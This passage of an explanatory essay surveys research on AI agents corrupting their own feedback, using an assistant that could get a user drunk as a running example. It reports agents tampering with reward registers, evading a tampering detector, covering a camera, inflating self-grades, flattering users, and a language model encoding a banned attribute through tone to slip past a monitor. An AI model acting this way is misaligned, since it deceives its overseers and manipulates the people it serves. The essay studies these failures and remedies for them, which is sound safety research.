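The agent with secure feedback could not gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is a rough estimate of how often tampering happens by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched this rate.

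Much of the improvement came from approval alone, without decoupling. Those agents maximised approval one step at a time, so they had no reason to seek out the blocks. They collected apples normally until they came across a register, then threw it or carried it around to raise their feedback. Decoupling reduced this opportunistic tampering. In a second task, approval agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. The researchers attribute this to the approval signal, which they had trained to discourage tampering in that task.

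Another experiment penalised the ordinary agent whenever a neural network detected tampering. The detector fired in 98% of episodes with a tampering agent it had not been trained on. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks a little at a time, and tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes.

Drawing the action and the question separately is not quite enough with Q-learning. Suppose the assistant's preferences fluctuate during training. In weeks when it favours wine, it serves more wine and asks more questions about it. Over the whole training period, Ana is therefore drunk more often when it asks about wine than when it asks about dinner, even though each night's draws were independent. The researchers correct for this by giving an answer more weight when the assistant was less likely to ask that question.

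One test of the correction used a tiny environment with two actions, one of which corrupted feedback. The agent favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the correction and in 15 without it. An ordinary approval agent never did so. In a separate test on 1,000 randomly generated environments, decoupled approval with policy gradients reached at least 80% of the approver's own score in all of them, while ordinary approval did so in 35%.

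These experiments support the theory, but they provide little evidence about people. The approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, not from a human. The blocks could shift feedback up or down, but *REALab* acknowledges that they could not permanently raise it for one particular action. The apple experiments therefore did not test whether decoupled approval would work if drink made Ana favour drinking. The agents could also complete their tasks without touching the blocks, whereas Ana's assistant can hardly plan her evening without affecting her.

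### A related test with language models

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a simpler way to separate judgement from reward. They had two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, classify film reviews, do arithmetic and summarise news articles, then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition, a model's grade determined its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but an external measure of its performance determined the reward.

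On the summaries, models whose grades determined their rewards overrated themselves by about 0.92 on average, compared with about 0.55 for models with external rewards. Removing the link between grade and reward reduced the inflation but left considerable overconfidence. On the other two tasks, where the right answers were clear, models with external rewards showed almost no inflation or underrated themselves.

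The experiment shows that a language model can learn to exploit a judgement it controls, and that external rewards can weaken this tendency. It did not test decoupled approval, which still rewards the agent according to the judge's answers but asks the judge about a separately chosen action. The judge was also the model itself, not a person whose judgement the model might impair.

Africa and Ting warn that separating grades from rewards may not be enough for more capable models. A model might inflate its grades because it recognises that people will use them to decide whether to trust or deploy it. Similarly, Ana's assistant might flatter her so that she keeps her subscription, even if her answers had no effect on its training.

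## Does it help to limit the agent's optimisation?

Designers could also leave Ana's ratings unchanged and make the assistant pursue them less thoroughly. Her 9 for a drunken evening does harm only if the assistant finds it and plans to get it again. The assistant might choose at random among the evenings she rates highly, plan only a short way ahead, or let someone else decide when it is unsure.

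### Choosing at random among good options

Everitt and colleagues analysed quantilisation, a method Jessica Taylor had proposed. A quantilising agent tries every state, lists those whose observed reward reaches some threshold, and picks one at random, with equal chances. It then goes to that state and stays there.

Suppose the assistant knows 20 evenings that Ana rates 7 or higher. She stays sober in 19 of them, and each is worth the 7 she gives it. In the other she drinks heavily, and she rates it 9 although it is worth 4. An assistant that maximises ratings always chooses the drinking evening. One that picks at random from the 20 chooses it one time in 20, and its evenings are worth (19 × 7 + 4) / 20 = 6.85 on average. The designers have to set the threshold carefully, though, because at 8 the drinking evening would be the only one on the list.

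Everitt and colleagues prove a worst-case guarantee for the method. As in their Theorem 16, they assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. With rewards between 0 and 1, at least half the states must have a reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth a reward of 0.9 or more, and so on. Let c be the largest share of states that may be corrupt, and let δ be the threshold.

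1. At least a share 1 − δ of all states gets onto the list.
2. At worst, every corrupt state is on the list and worth nothing. The agent then picks a sound state with probability at least 1 − c/(1 − δ).
3. A sound state on the list is worth at least δ, so the average true reward is at least δ(1 − c/(1 − δ)).
4. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √c, which guarantees an average of (1 − √c)². No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so the average regret is at most 1 − (1 − √c)².

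If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, agents that maximise ratings or treat them as evidence can lose nearly everything. The guarantee weakens quickly as corruption becomes more common, as these figures on Ana's scale show.

| Largest share of corrupt evenings | Best threshold | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.7 | 9.4 |
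| 1% | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 0.9 |

Acting at random improves the worst case because corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximising agent prefers, and a random choice doesn't favour them. If corrupt states were scattered at random, randomness would not help. Everitt and colleagues compare this to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most inputs but slow on a few, and that becomes more reliable if it shuffles the input first.

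The researchers tried the method on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile appeared to give a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles that each gave 0.9, and the remaining tiles gave 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantiliser, threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
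| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Quantilising did much better than Q-learning, and it did best when there were several goal tiles and one corrupt tile. With a single goal tile, the higher thresholds did much worse than the lowest, which is puzzling because that tile and the corrupt one both clear all three thresholds. Choosing between them with equal probability should give an average true reward of about 0.45 at every threshold, and the paper does not explain the difference. The theorem offers no guarantee here, because most of the tiles give too little reward to meet its assumptions.

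Individual runs also varied widely, because the agent stays with whatever it draws. Ana's average of 6.85, too, includes a 1 in 20 chance that the assistant gets her drunk every night.

Most agents can't earn reward by staying in one place, so Everitt and colleagues also define a general version that samples whole policies. The policies it samples from must earn their rewards in different states. Otherwise, if a corrupt state has many routes to it, they could all lead there. Making an ordinary agent act at random some of the time fails for a similar reason, because when most actions lead to the corrupt state, most random actions do too. The general version has a weaker guarantee, and Everitt and colleagues consider it unsuitable for practical use.

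Careful counting would not be enough for Ana anyway. A sensor that fails in the shower still works in the kitchen, but Ana overrates the theatre and the bowling alley as well as the bar when she is drunk. Suppose each of the 19 sober evenings also has a drunken version that she rates 9 and that is worth 4. Then 20 of the 39 options are drunken, and a random pick is worth about 5.5 on average. Evenings on which the assistant flatters her or keeps her up late could add more overrated options. Raising the threshold would make things worse, because it would exclude the accurate 7s before the inflated 9s.

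Quantilisation therefore suits corruption that is rare or hard to bring about. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an agent might need a very deliberate sequence of actions to take over its own reward signal, so few policies would do it. Impairing a person's judgement, for example by getting them drunk, is much easier.

### Looking only a short way ahead

An assistant that ignores the future can't carry out long schemes, such as giving Ana the drug that she hates on the first day and praises from then on. But a short horizon alone makes the drunken evening more attractive, because the 9 comes that night and the hangover's 3 comes too late to matter. In the earlier calculation, the hangover deterred the assistant only when the next day counted more than half as much as the evening.

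Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the short horizon but add an overseer who looks ahead on the agent's behalf. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary agent chooses each action to maximise its reward now plus the rewards it expects later. In state s, a MONA agent chooses the action a that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without observing what the action leads to.

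Suppose the assistant proposes a plan at six o'clock, and Ana, who is sober, scores how good it sounds. At eleven she rates the evening. A quiet dinner gets a 7 both times. A wine tasting gets a 6 at six o'clock, but it turns into heavy drinking and gets a 9 at eleven. An ordinary agent adds the two scores and prefers the tasting by 15 to 14. A MONA agent credits the proposal only with the six o'clock score, so it prefers dinner by 7 to 6.

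The tasting only had to sound less appealing to Ana than dinner; she did not need to foresee that it would impair her judgement. If she had given the tasting an 8, the assistant would have taken her there.

Farquhar and colleagues use the same kind of causal diagram as Everitt, Carey and colleagues to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or later rewards. It still has an incentive to control the current reward and approval. The assistant could gain by describing the tasting so that it sounded like an 8, but not by getting Ana drunk so that she would approve of its next proposal more readily.

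The researchers tested the method on three tasks, using the same feedback for the ordinary and MONA agents. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very simple tests, which poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. On average over ten training runs, the MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. Because the model already wrote good code, the researchers had told it at the start to act as a bad programmer, and they think this subtly affected what it learned.

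In a second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to accept it. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model's performance did not change, and it scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

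The monitor's approval seems to have contributed little. The researchers once accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and got similar results. This task is therefore better evidence that cutting off later rewards helps than that an overseer's foresight does.

The third task was a small grid world in which an agent pushes a block into a hole and a camera ends the episode when it detects the block going in. An agent with a long horizon used one block to cover the camera, then pushed both into the hole and collected two rewards. The MONA agent pushed in a single block. The approval it was trained on came from a policy that already behaved well, with random errors added in some versions. The agent needed a longer horizon to perform well when the errors were larger, but even with large errors, at some horizons it behaved well without covering the camera.

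All three tasks used automatic feedback, and no agent could impair a person. The results support the claim that MONA removes the reward for setting up a trick in advance, but they don't show how well people would do at approving plans.

### What an overseer may know

MONA stops working if the overseer's approval depends on the outcome of the agent's actions. In another version of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used its success as the approval. The model that rewrote the applications again learned to slant them so that the fixed copy would pick up on nationality.

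Designers might reintroduce the problem by giving the overseer advice that looks sensible. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if the overseer consults a prediction market, traders might predict a high reward without mentioning that the agent would get it improperly. If Ana's friends bet on the rating she would give at eleven, they would bet on the wine tasting. Anyone who approves the plan has to judge whether the evening will be good for her, rather than whether she will say it was.

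Liang and colleagues (2025) propose nearly the opposite remedy for flattery, which is to show people the simulated outcome of an AI's advice before they rate it. This might help Ana, since she would think less of an evening if she knew about the hangover. Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes gives an agent a reason to influence those outcomes over several steps. They prefer feedback based on foresight and would deal with flattery by other means.

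Preventing flattery does require other methods, because MONA can't stop misbehaviour that is rewarded within a single step. In the programming task, for example, a model could still write code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. The length of a step therefore matters a great deal. If one step ran from six to eleven, the 9 given while drunk would be the immediate reward for serving wine, and the assistant would serve it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately.

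The method also rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that expert players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. For this reason, they did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, and advised developers to monitor those systems more closely instead. They suggest that letting an agent plan a few steps ahead might be a compromise, although in the grid world longer horizons usually improved performance but also made the camera trick more likely.

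### Handing choices to an advisor

An agent can't learn from a mistake that ruins everything afterwards. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state that causes such a permanent loss a "trap". In one simple world, action a earns 1 in every round, while action b leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In another world, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can only find out by risking the trap. A drug that made Ana permanently dependent would be a trap for her assistant.

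Kosoy's solution is to let the agent hand some of its choices to an advisor. The agent watches what the advisor does and gradually learns to act alone:

1. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves.
2. For some number of rounds, it plans as if one of these hypotheses were true, choosing likelier ones more often.
3. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action according to every hypothesis still on the list. If so, it acts. If not, it lets the advisor choose.
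4. It updates its beliefs after each round and discards any hypothesis that has become too unlikely.

The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that in every state it has more than some minimum probability, ε, of taking an action that is best in the long run. It may otherwise choose quite badly. One of the hypotheses must also be true.

Kosoy proves that the agent's average regret then approaches zero as its horizon grows. If γ is the weight of each round relative to the one before, the regret is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Making the horizon 10,000 times longer therefore cuts the upper bound on regret to a tenth and allows about ten times as many delegations. The bound also rises steeply with the number of hypotheses, so the guarantee may be weak for an assistant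 that considers many of them.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) extends this to corrupt states, in which both the reward and the advisor stop being reliable. It assumes that the agent starts in an uncorrupted state, that the advisor never takes it from an uncorrupted state to a corrupt one, and that the agent loses almost nothing in the long run by avoiding corruption. Under these assumptions, regret has the same limit as before. The proof treats each corrupt state as inescapable and worthless, whatever rewards the agent would observe there.

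Suppose a sober friend of Ana's acts as the advisor. The assistant has two hypotheses. In the first, heavy drinking corrupts Ana's judgement and the friend will never order it. In the second, heavy drinking is best for her and the friend will order it at least 10% of the time. Her ratings of 9 fit both hypotheses. The assistant lets the friend choose 30 times, and the friend never orders heavy drinking. If the second hypothesis were true, this would happen at most 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of the time, so the assistant can learn to avoid heavy drinking without trying it on Ana.

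This is an advantage over the designs in which the assistant has to see how Ana behaves when drunk. But the designers now have to assume that the friend is sane, and many sensible people would not meet that assumption. Friends buy each other drinks, and sober people often decide to get drunk. If Ana were her own advisor and opened a second bottle one Friday, she would violate the condition that the advisor never leads the agent into corruption. The assistant might then learn that serving wine was safe. Kosoy calls the requirement unrealistic for humans because it assumes that the advisor can already avoid any catastrophe.

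Kosoy's earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes a model in which the agent sees no rewards and must learn what matters from the advisor's choices. Manipulating the advisor counts as corruption in this model. The advisor may make mistakes, but serious ones must become less likely as the horizon grows. The advisor must also avoid corruption as if the agent would behave as badly as possible afterwards, a condition Kosoy calls generally much too strong.

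In the comments, Kosoy gives an example with three actions: a trap, a useless action and a useful one. An advisor who chose the useful action only slightly more often than the useless one might earn little more than half the possible reward. The agent could do better than the advisor by watching which action the advisor chose most often, then taking it every time, which would earn nearly all the reward. The number of times the agent delegates to the advisor grows as the two-thirds power of the horizon, so if the constant were 1, it would delegate about 10,000 times in a million rounds.

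That model does not distinguish between degrees of corruption, which the post leaves for later work. Degrees matter with alcohol, because a friend who would never order a fourth bottle may still pour a first glass that affects Ana's judgement a little. A follow-up, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, replaces the model's definition of a reliable advisor with a more general one.

### What each restraint costs and misses

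The table compares how the three methods handle different ways of corrupting Ana's judgement.

| Situation | Random choice | MONA | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting her drunk tonight | Happens as often as drunken evenings appear on the list | No gain if the plan sounds worse than dinner to a sober overseer | Avoided if the advisor never does it |
| Giving her a drug she hates at first and praises later | Unlikely if few plans involve it | No gain from the later praise | Avoided if the advisor never does it |
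| Flattering her just before she answers | Likely, since it can accompany any evening | Still pays | Avoided only if the advisor never does it |
| She is already drunk when the assistant starts | No protection | Works only with another, sober overseer | No guarantee |

Random choice requires the least of people, since nobody has to be sober or wise, but the assistant rarely picks the best honest evenings. If one of the 20 evenings were worth 10, the assistant would choose it only one time in 20. With MONA, the assistant misses evenings that Ana would love but can't imagine enjoying, and someone has to approve its steps throughout training. Delegation loses little value in the long run if its assumptions hold, but those assumptions are the hardest to meet because the advisor can't lapse into corruption even once.

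Combining methods could make up for some of these weaknesses. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using MONA alongside methods that catch single-step tricks, and Everitt and colleagues suggest combining quantilisation with imperfect forms of decoupled feedback. Suppose a sober Ana crossed 18 of the 20 drunken evenings off the list of 39 in advance. A random pick from the remaining 21 would be worth about 6.7 on average, compared with 5.5 from the full list.

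## When is an altered judgement an error rather than a change of mind?

Every result so far assumes that each of Ana's evenings has a true value. The drinking evening was worth 4 by assumption, so her rating of 9 was an error. Few people would object to calling it an error when the cause is one night of wine. But an assistant could also change Ana permanently, and then there would be no unaffected Ana to judge what the change was worth. Designers can't treat every lasting change as damage, because some are good for people.

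Suppose the assistant could get Ana drunk for an evening, make her permanently dependent on a drug, or send her on a course that teaches her to enjoy opera, which she has always found dull. The table shows how she would rate each. She would rate her usual quiet dinners 7 throughout.

| | Beforehand | At the time | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drunken evening | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Lasting drug dependence | 2 | 2 at first, then 8 | 8 |
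| Opera course | 2 | 2 at first, then 8 | 8 |

The drug is hypothetical and probably less harmful than real ones. Its numbers deliberately match those of the opera course. Most people would say that the drug corrupts Ana's judgement and the course educates it, but nobody could tell which was which from her ratings.

### Five possible standards

Designers could base the true value on Ana's judgement at one of these times, or on what she would think if she were informed and unimpaired, or they could require all of these judgements to agree. The next table shows whether the assistant's choice would rank above a quiet dinner under each standard.

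| Standard | Drunken evening | Drug dependence | Opera course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her judgement beforehand | No | No | No |
| Her judgement at the time | Yes | Yes, in the long run | Yes, in the long run |
| Her judgement afterwards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Her informed, unimpaired judgement | Probably not | Probably not | Probably |
| Agreement among all of these | No | No | No |

Most people would want the answers to be no, no and yes.

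Ana's judgement before the assistant acts has the advantage that the assistant cannot later change it. But relying on it rules out the opera course and anything else she would have to learn to like. The result also depends on when the assistant arrives. If Ana were already dependent on the drug, her earlier judgement would favour it, and helping her give it up would count as a failure.

If whatever she sincerely thinks at that moment is true, nobody can corrupt her judgement, and the assistant should pour the wine. This counts against treating her judgement at the time as the standard, though that standard has some appeal because she is the one living through the evening.

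Judging by hindsight works well for the wine and the opera. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind by Paul and Sunstein. They treat a nudge, a gentle push towards some choice, as legitimate if the people it affects later consider themselves better off. Pettigrew replied that this test can mislead when the nudge has manipulated their preferences. Ana's drug is an extreme example, because it also produces her later judgement.

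Pettigrew's own test requires people to agree, both before and after the nudge, that it is beneficial. That rules out the drug, but it also rules out the opera course unless Ana already thinks she would benefit from it. Requiring more of her judgements to agree makes the test stricter, so if Ana were dependent on the drug, she could veto her own treatment.

Averaging the judgements doesn't help much. Pettigrew has proposed that people facing decisions that will change them should take a weighted average of how their different selves value the outcomes. If the later Ana's rating has weight w and the earlier Ana's has weight 1 − w, the opera course is worth 2(1 − w) + 8w = 2 + 6w. This beats dinner only if w is above 5/6, and then the drug beats dinner too. To accept the course and reject the drug, the designers would have to give the later Ana more weight in one case than in the other, and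 nothing in her ratings justifies that.

### The informed and unimpaired judge

Only the informed, unimpaired Ana seems to get all three cases right, but that is partly because calling her "unimpaired" already settles much of the question. If we count the drug as an impairment but not the opera course, we will reject the change caused by the drug and accept the one caused by the course, but this standard gives us no way to decide which is an impairment.

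Philosophers have tried to describe such a judge without that circularity. According to Carroll and colleagues, Brandt described an ideal observer as fully informed, vividly imaginative, impartial and calm, but "otherwise normal". Firth went further and required omniscience. Yudkowsky's proposal for AI, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, appeals to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

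A fully informed judge could give strange advice. An Ana who knew how every opera ended might find the course tedious, though the real Ana would enjoy the suspense. Designers could ask what the informed Ana would want for the real one, but the informed Ana would still need to know what loving opera is like, and perhaps she could learn this only by coming to love it. Vividly understanding the drug's appeal might make her crave it. So becoming fully informed could change the judge, or even impair her.

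Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has a single "true reward function" covering all her selves. Even if she does, they see only two ways to learn it. One is to work backwards from her biased feedback, which requires a correct account of her biases. The other is to put her in a condition where her feedback has no bias, which they think no real person can reach.

### A model without a true reward

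Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption that one reward function is the true one. Their model, the dynamic reward MDP, has five parts:

- a set of states of the world
- a set Θ of possible conditions of the person, which they call cognitive states
- a set of actions
- a transition function, which gives the probability of the next state and the next condition, based on the current state, the current condition and the action
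- a reward function R_θ for each condition θ in Θ.

A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change this state through the transition function. Any of the reward functions can score any moment, so sober Ana can evaluate a drunken evening, and vice versa.

The corrupt reward MDP, by contrast, contains one true reward function, and any departure from it is corruption. In the dynamic model, sober Ana's 4 and drunk Ana's 9 are just two evaluations of the same evening. Adding her condition to the state, as in the earlier model, lets an agent predict which rating she will give but doesn't determine which one should count.

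If some policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the agent can follow it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the problem "normatively ambiguous". In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist for as long as it keeps showing them. He evaluates its actions as follows.

| | System does nothing | System shows him conspiracy theories |
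|---|---|---|
| Bob as he naturally is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Each Bob would want his own preference to apply even when he was the other Bob, so no policy satisfies both.

Another example has the same mathematical structure and numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she doesn't want the nudge. Once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people who would leave Bob alone would nudge Diana, although others might find that paternalistic.

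If it is right to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, no general formula that uses only the states, transitions and rewards can get both cases right. Ana's drug and her opera course pose the same problem. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller description might include whatever distinguishes the two cases. Their argument therefore allows for a right answer, but shows that designers may need information that the ratings leave out to find it.

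### Eight notions of alignment

The table compares eight objectives an AI system could have when people's reward functions change. It shows what the system would do to Bob under each objective if he started in his natural condition.

| Objective | How it scores the system's actions | Effect on Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By his reward function at each moment | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Rewards changing people who will then be easier to satisfy |
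| Final reward | By his reward function at the end | Makes him a conspiracy theorist | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | By his reward function at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in whatever he wanted at the start |
| Natural shifts | By the reward functions he would have had if the system had done nothing | Leaves him alone | Can't help him improve on how he would have developed anyway |
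| Constrained real-time reward | By his reward function at each moment, with a ban on changing how it develops | Leaves him alone | May permit little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | By his present reward function, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Misses delayed harm and long-term benefits |
| Privileged reward | By one reward function the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Someone has to choose correctly |
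| ParetoUD | By whether every reward function he could have would prefer the result to inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

With real-time reward, the system harms Bob if it looks at least three steps ahead. Showing him conspiracy theories three times earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing earns 30. With final reward, showing him conspiracy theories is worthwhile even if the system looks only one step ahead, because Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he gives his verdict. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary RLHF resembles final reward, since people compare a chatbot's answers after reading them.

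Adding up the scores this way assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs. If natural Bob scored becoming a conspiracy theorist low enough to prevent it, the other Bob could raise his own score in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

The objectives that leave Bob alone fail in other cases. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, initial reward and myopic reward both keep him that way. Repeating the reward learning periodically may not help, because he would ask for more of the same.

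Initial reward can also lead a system to push people to change. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition urges him to become a poet and keeps him writing although he is miserable. Natural shifts leads to the same result, because Derek would go on longing to be a poet if the system left him alone.

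Some remedies for corruption share these weaknesses. Judging Ana's evenings by the assistant's present standards resembles initial reward, and judging them by what she would have said under a default policy resembles natural shifts. Neither gives the assistant a good reason to suggest the opera course.

ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, is the most cautious. It allows only policies that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as doing nothing. Among these, it picks one that can't be replaced with another that some versions rate higher and none rate lower. This prevents the assistant from getting Ana drunk or dependent, since sober Ana objects, but it also forbids the opera course, because the Ana who hasn't taken it objects.

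ParetoUD gives a veto to every version of Ana the assistant could bring about, whether or not it intends to. If a very persuasive assistant could make her loathe quiet dinners, that version of her could veto a quiet dinner tonight. So ParetoUD may become more restrictive as the assistant gets better at influencing her.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. One simple example is enough to show that an objective can fail, but their examples don't show how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues also assume that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning, which may not be true of a system that people already use every day. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat a changing self.

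*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that alignment methods still tend to treat a set of values, or a user's current preferences, as a fixed target. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting how much a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline policy, with one limit on the shift in a single step and another on the total over time.

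A limit on how fast Ana's ratings can change might separate the drug from her opera course. Under a limit of 1 point per step, a course of 12 lessons that each raised her rating of opera by half a point would be allowed, but a drug that raised it by 6 points at once would not. However, the assistant could give her the drug in 12 small doses, and Ana might fall in love with opera at a single performance. The limit would reduce the damage from some bad influences, but it wouldn't identify which influences are bad.

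### How the change came about

The obvious difference between the drug and the course is how they change Ana. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that kept Ana from discovering opera could also violate that standard.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers what designers should do when people's answers to moral questions change over time. If someone's later answers reflect better-formed preferences, designers could give them more weight. If the answers vary randomly, designers could use learning methods that tolerate noise. They might want to ignore a change if the person was no longer considering all the information in front of her. In each case, they need to know why the answers changed.

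For Ana, they might ask whether she chose the change, understood what was happening, and could have stopped. She can quit the opera course after any lesson, but she can't easily stop taking the drug. This test is a useful guide, but it doesn't define legitimate change, because children don't choose most of their education, and an adult might knowingly choose a drug that she will later be unable to give up.

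*New circumstances, new values?* (Armstrong, 2017) describes a harder case. Most people see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, and most object to brainwashing. But a sufficiently capable AI might completely rewrite someone's goals in such a conversation. Armstrong notes that people have fallen in love in less time than that, and that nobody knows how hard it would be to cause such an effect deliberately.

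If he is right, persuasion and brainwashing could look the same from the outside and differ mainly in how much they change the person. A list of acceptable methods would then provide little protection. Ana's consent to a chat would also mean less, because she has in mind the sort of chat people can have with each other. Armstrong offers this as a warning, not as evidence that any system can do it. The sycophantic chatbot that Cheng and colleagues tested shifted people's views of a dispute, a much smaller change than replacing their goals.

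*REALab* avoids these difficulties by fixing the standard in advance as the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation. It counts both a momentary distortion of her feedback and a lasting distortion of her preferences as corruption. It can treat them alike because altering the process that produces the feedback is equivalent, for the agent, to altering each piece of feedback, provided the agent receives the same numbers.

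This makes sense for a platform that has to score agents, and it gives the expected result for the wine and the drug. The result for the opera course depends on whether teaching counts as manipulation, and on whether Ana's idealised preferences include a taste she has yet to acquire. The definition works only after someone has answered those questions by other means.

### Why trust sober Ana?

Many methods for dealing with corruption rely on Ana's sober judgement. We have good reasons to trust it over her drunken judgement, but most of them would lead us to trust the wrong judgement in some other case.

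Sober Ana may have more information than drunk Ana, since she knows about the hangover and can compare the evening with others. But drunk Ana knows what the evening feels like, and sober Ana may have forgotten much of that. Extra information can't fully justify a preference for sober Ana's judgement anyway, because a person's judgement can be corrupted even when she has all the relevant facts. If drunk Ana knows that she will have a headache and doesn't care, telling her again will not change her rating. The problem is then how she weighs the facts, and we need another reason to prefer sober Ana's weighing.

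Sober Ana's judgement is also more stable. She would give the drinking evening a 4 on Tuesday and again on Thursday, but by the next morning she no longer holds the 9 she gave while drunk. Stability is useful evidence when its cause is harmless. Otherwise it can favour the wrong judge, because a permanently dependent Ana could rate the drug 8 every day for the rest of her life.

The next morning, Ana may disown the 9 and blame the wine. People often have good reasons to disown earlier opinions, but disowning one isn't by itself evidence of an error. The opera lover disowns her old boredom, the dependent Ana might disown her old caution, and Bob the conspiracy theorist thinks he used to be naive.

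Perhaps the best reason to trust Ana's sober judgement is that she might trust it even when drunk. She thinks the evening deserves a 9 while drunk, but she probably doesn't think wine has made her a better judge of evenings. If someone asked her whose opinion should decide whether to repeat the evening every week, she might well tell them to ask her tomorrow. The drunk drivers in the simulator study similarly didn't claim to drive better than when sober. Researchers would have to test whether drinkers defer to their sober selves about an evening out, and some drinkers would surely insist that they are more honest after a few drinks.

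Asking Ana whom she trusts could also distinguish the drug from the opera course, although her ratings are the same for both. Before the course, she might rate opera 2 but accept that someone who had studied it would hear things she misses. She would be much less likely to accept that the drug would make her a better judge of her own life. Carroll and colleagues' model can't represent such opinions directly, because its reward functions evaluate actions and states, not changes from one reward function to another. They suggest adding evaluations of such changes in future work.

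The test fails when an influence changes whom Ana trusts. A cult might persuade her that she will see clearly only once she has joined, and then persuade her that she now does. Both her earlier and her later self would trust the later one. Armstrong's ten-minute conversation could have the same effect, and he warns that people's preferences about their own preferences will not be enough. The test works better for wine because its effects wear off and a drinker usually knows that alcohol can impair her judgement, even if she underestimates how much it has.

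### When an altered state judges better

Sobriety doesn't guarantee good judgement. Suppose Ana is so shy that she arrives at a party convinced everyone dislikes her, and she rates the party 3. After a glass of wine she relaxes, notices that people are pleased to see her, and rates it 7. The wine has altered her judgement, but the 7 may be the more accurate rating.

Suppose Ana is depressed and rates every evening 2, including evenings she would normally love. Medication brings her ratings back to 7. If the designers had declared being drug-free a safe condition, they would have to treat the medication as corruption and the rating of 2 as the truth.

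Designers could sometimes check which Ana is right. For example, they could ask the other guests at the party whether they were pleased to see her, as Bègue and colleagues used independent judges to check how well drinkers had spoken. If a condition makes Ana worse at questions with known answers, designers have reason to trust her less on questions without them. Several of the earlier studies suggest that alcohol has this effect. But such checks would not settle every disagreement, because two people can agree on every fact about an evening, including how much everyone enjoyed it, and still disagree about whether it was worth the headache.

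So a safe condition is better understood as one in which Ana has shown that she judges reliably. For most people, that usually includes being sober, but sobriety is not always necessary or sufficient.

### If pleasure is all that matters

A hedonist, who believes that only pleasure is good in itself, would object to the original table of Ana's evenings. If Ana really felt wonderful, then on this view her pleasure was a real gain, and the evening might have been worth 9. The table gave it a 4, partly on the assumption that much of her rating did not reflect anything good.

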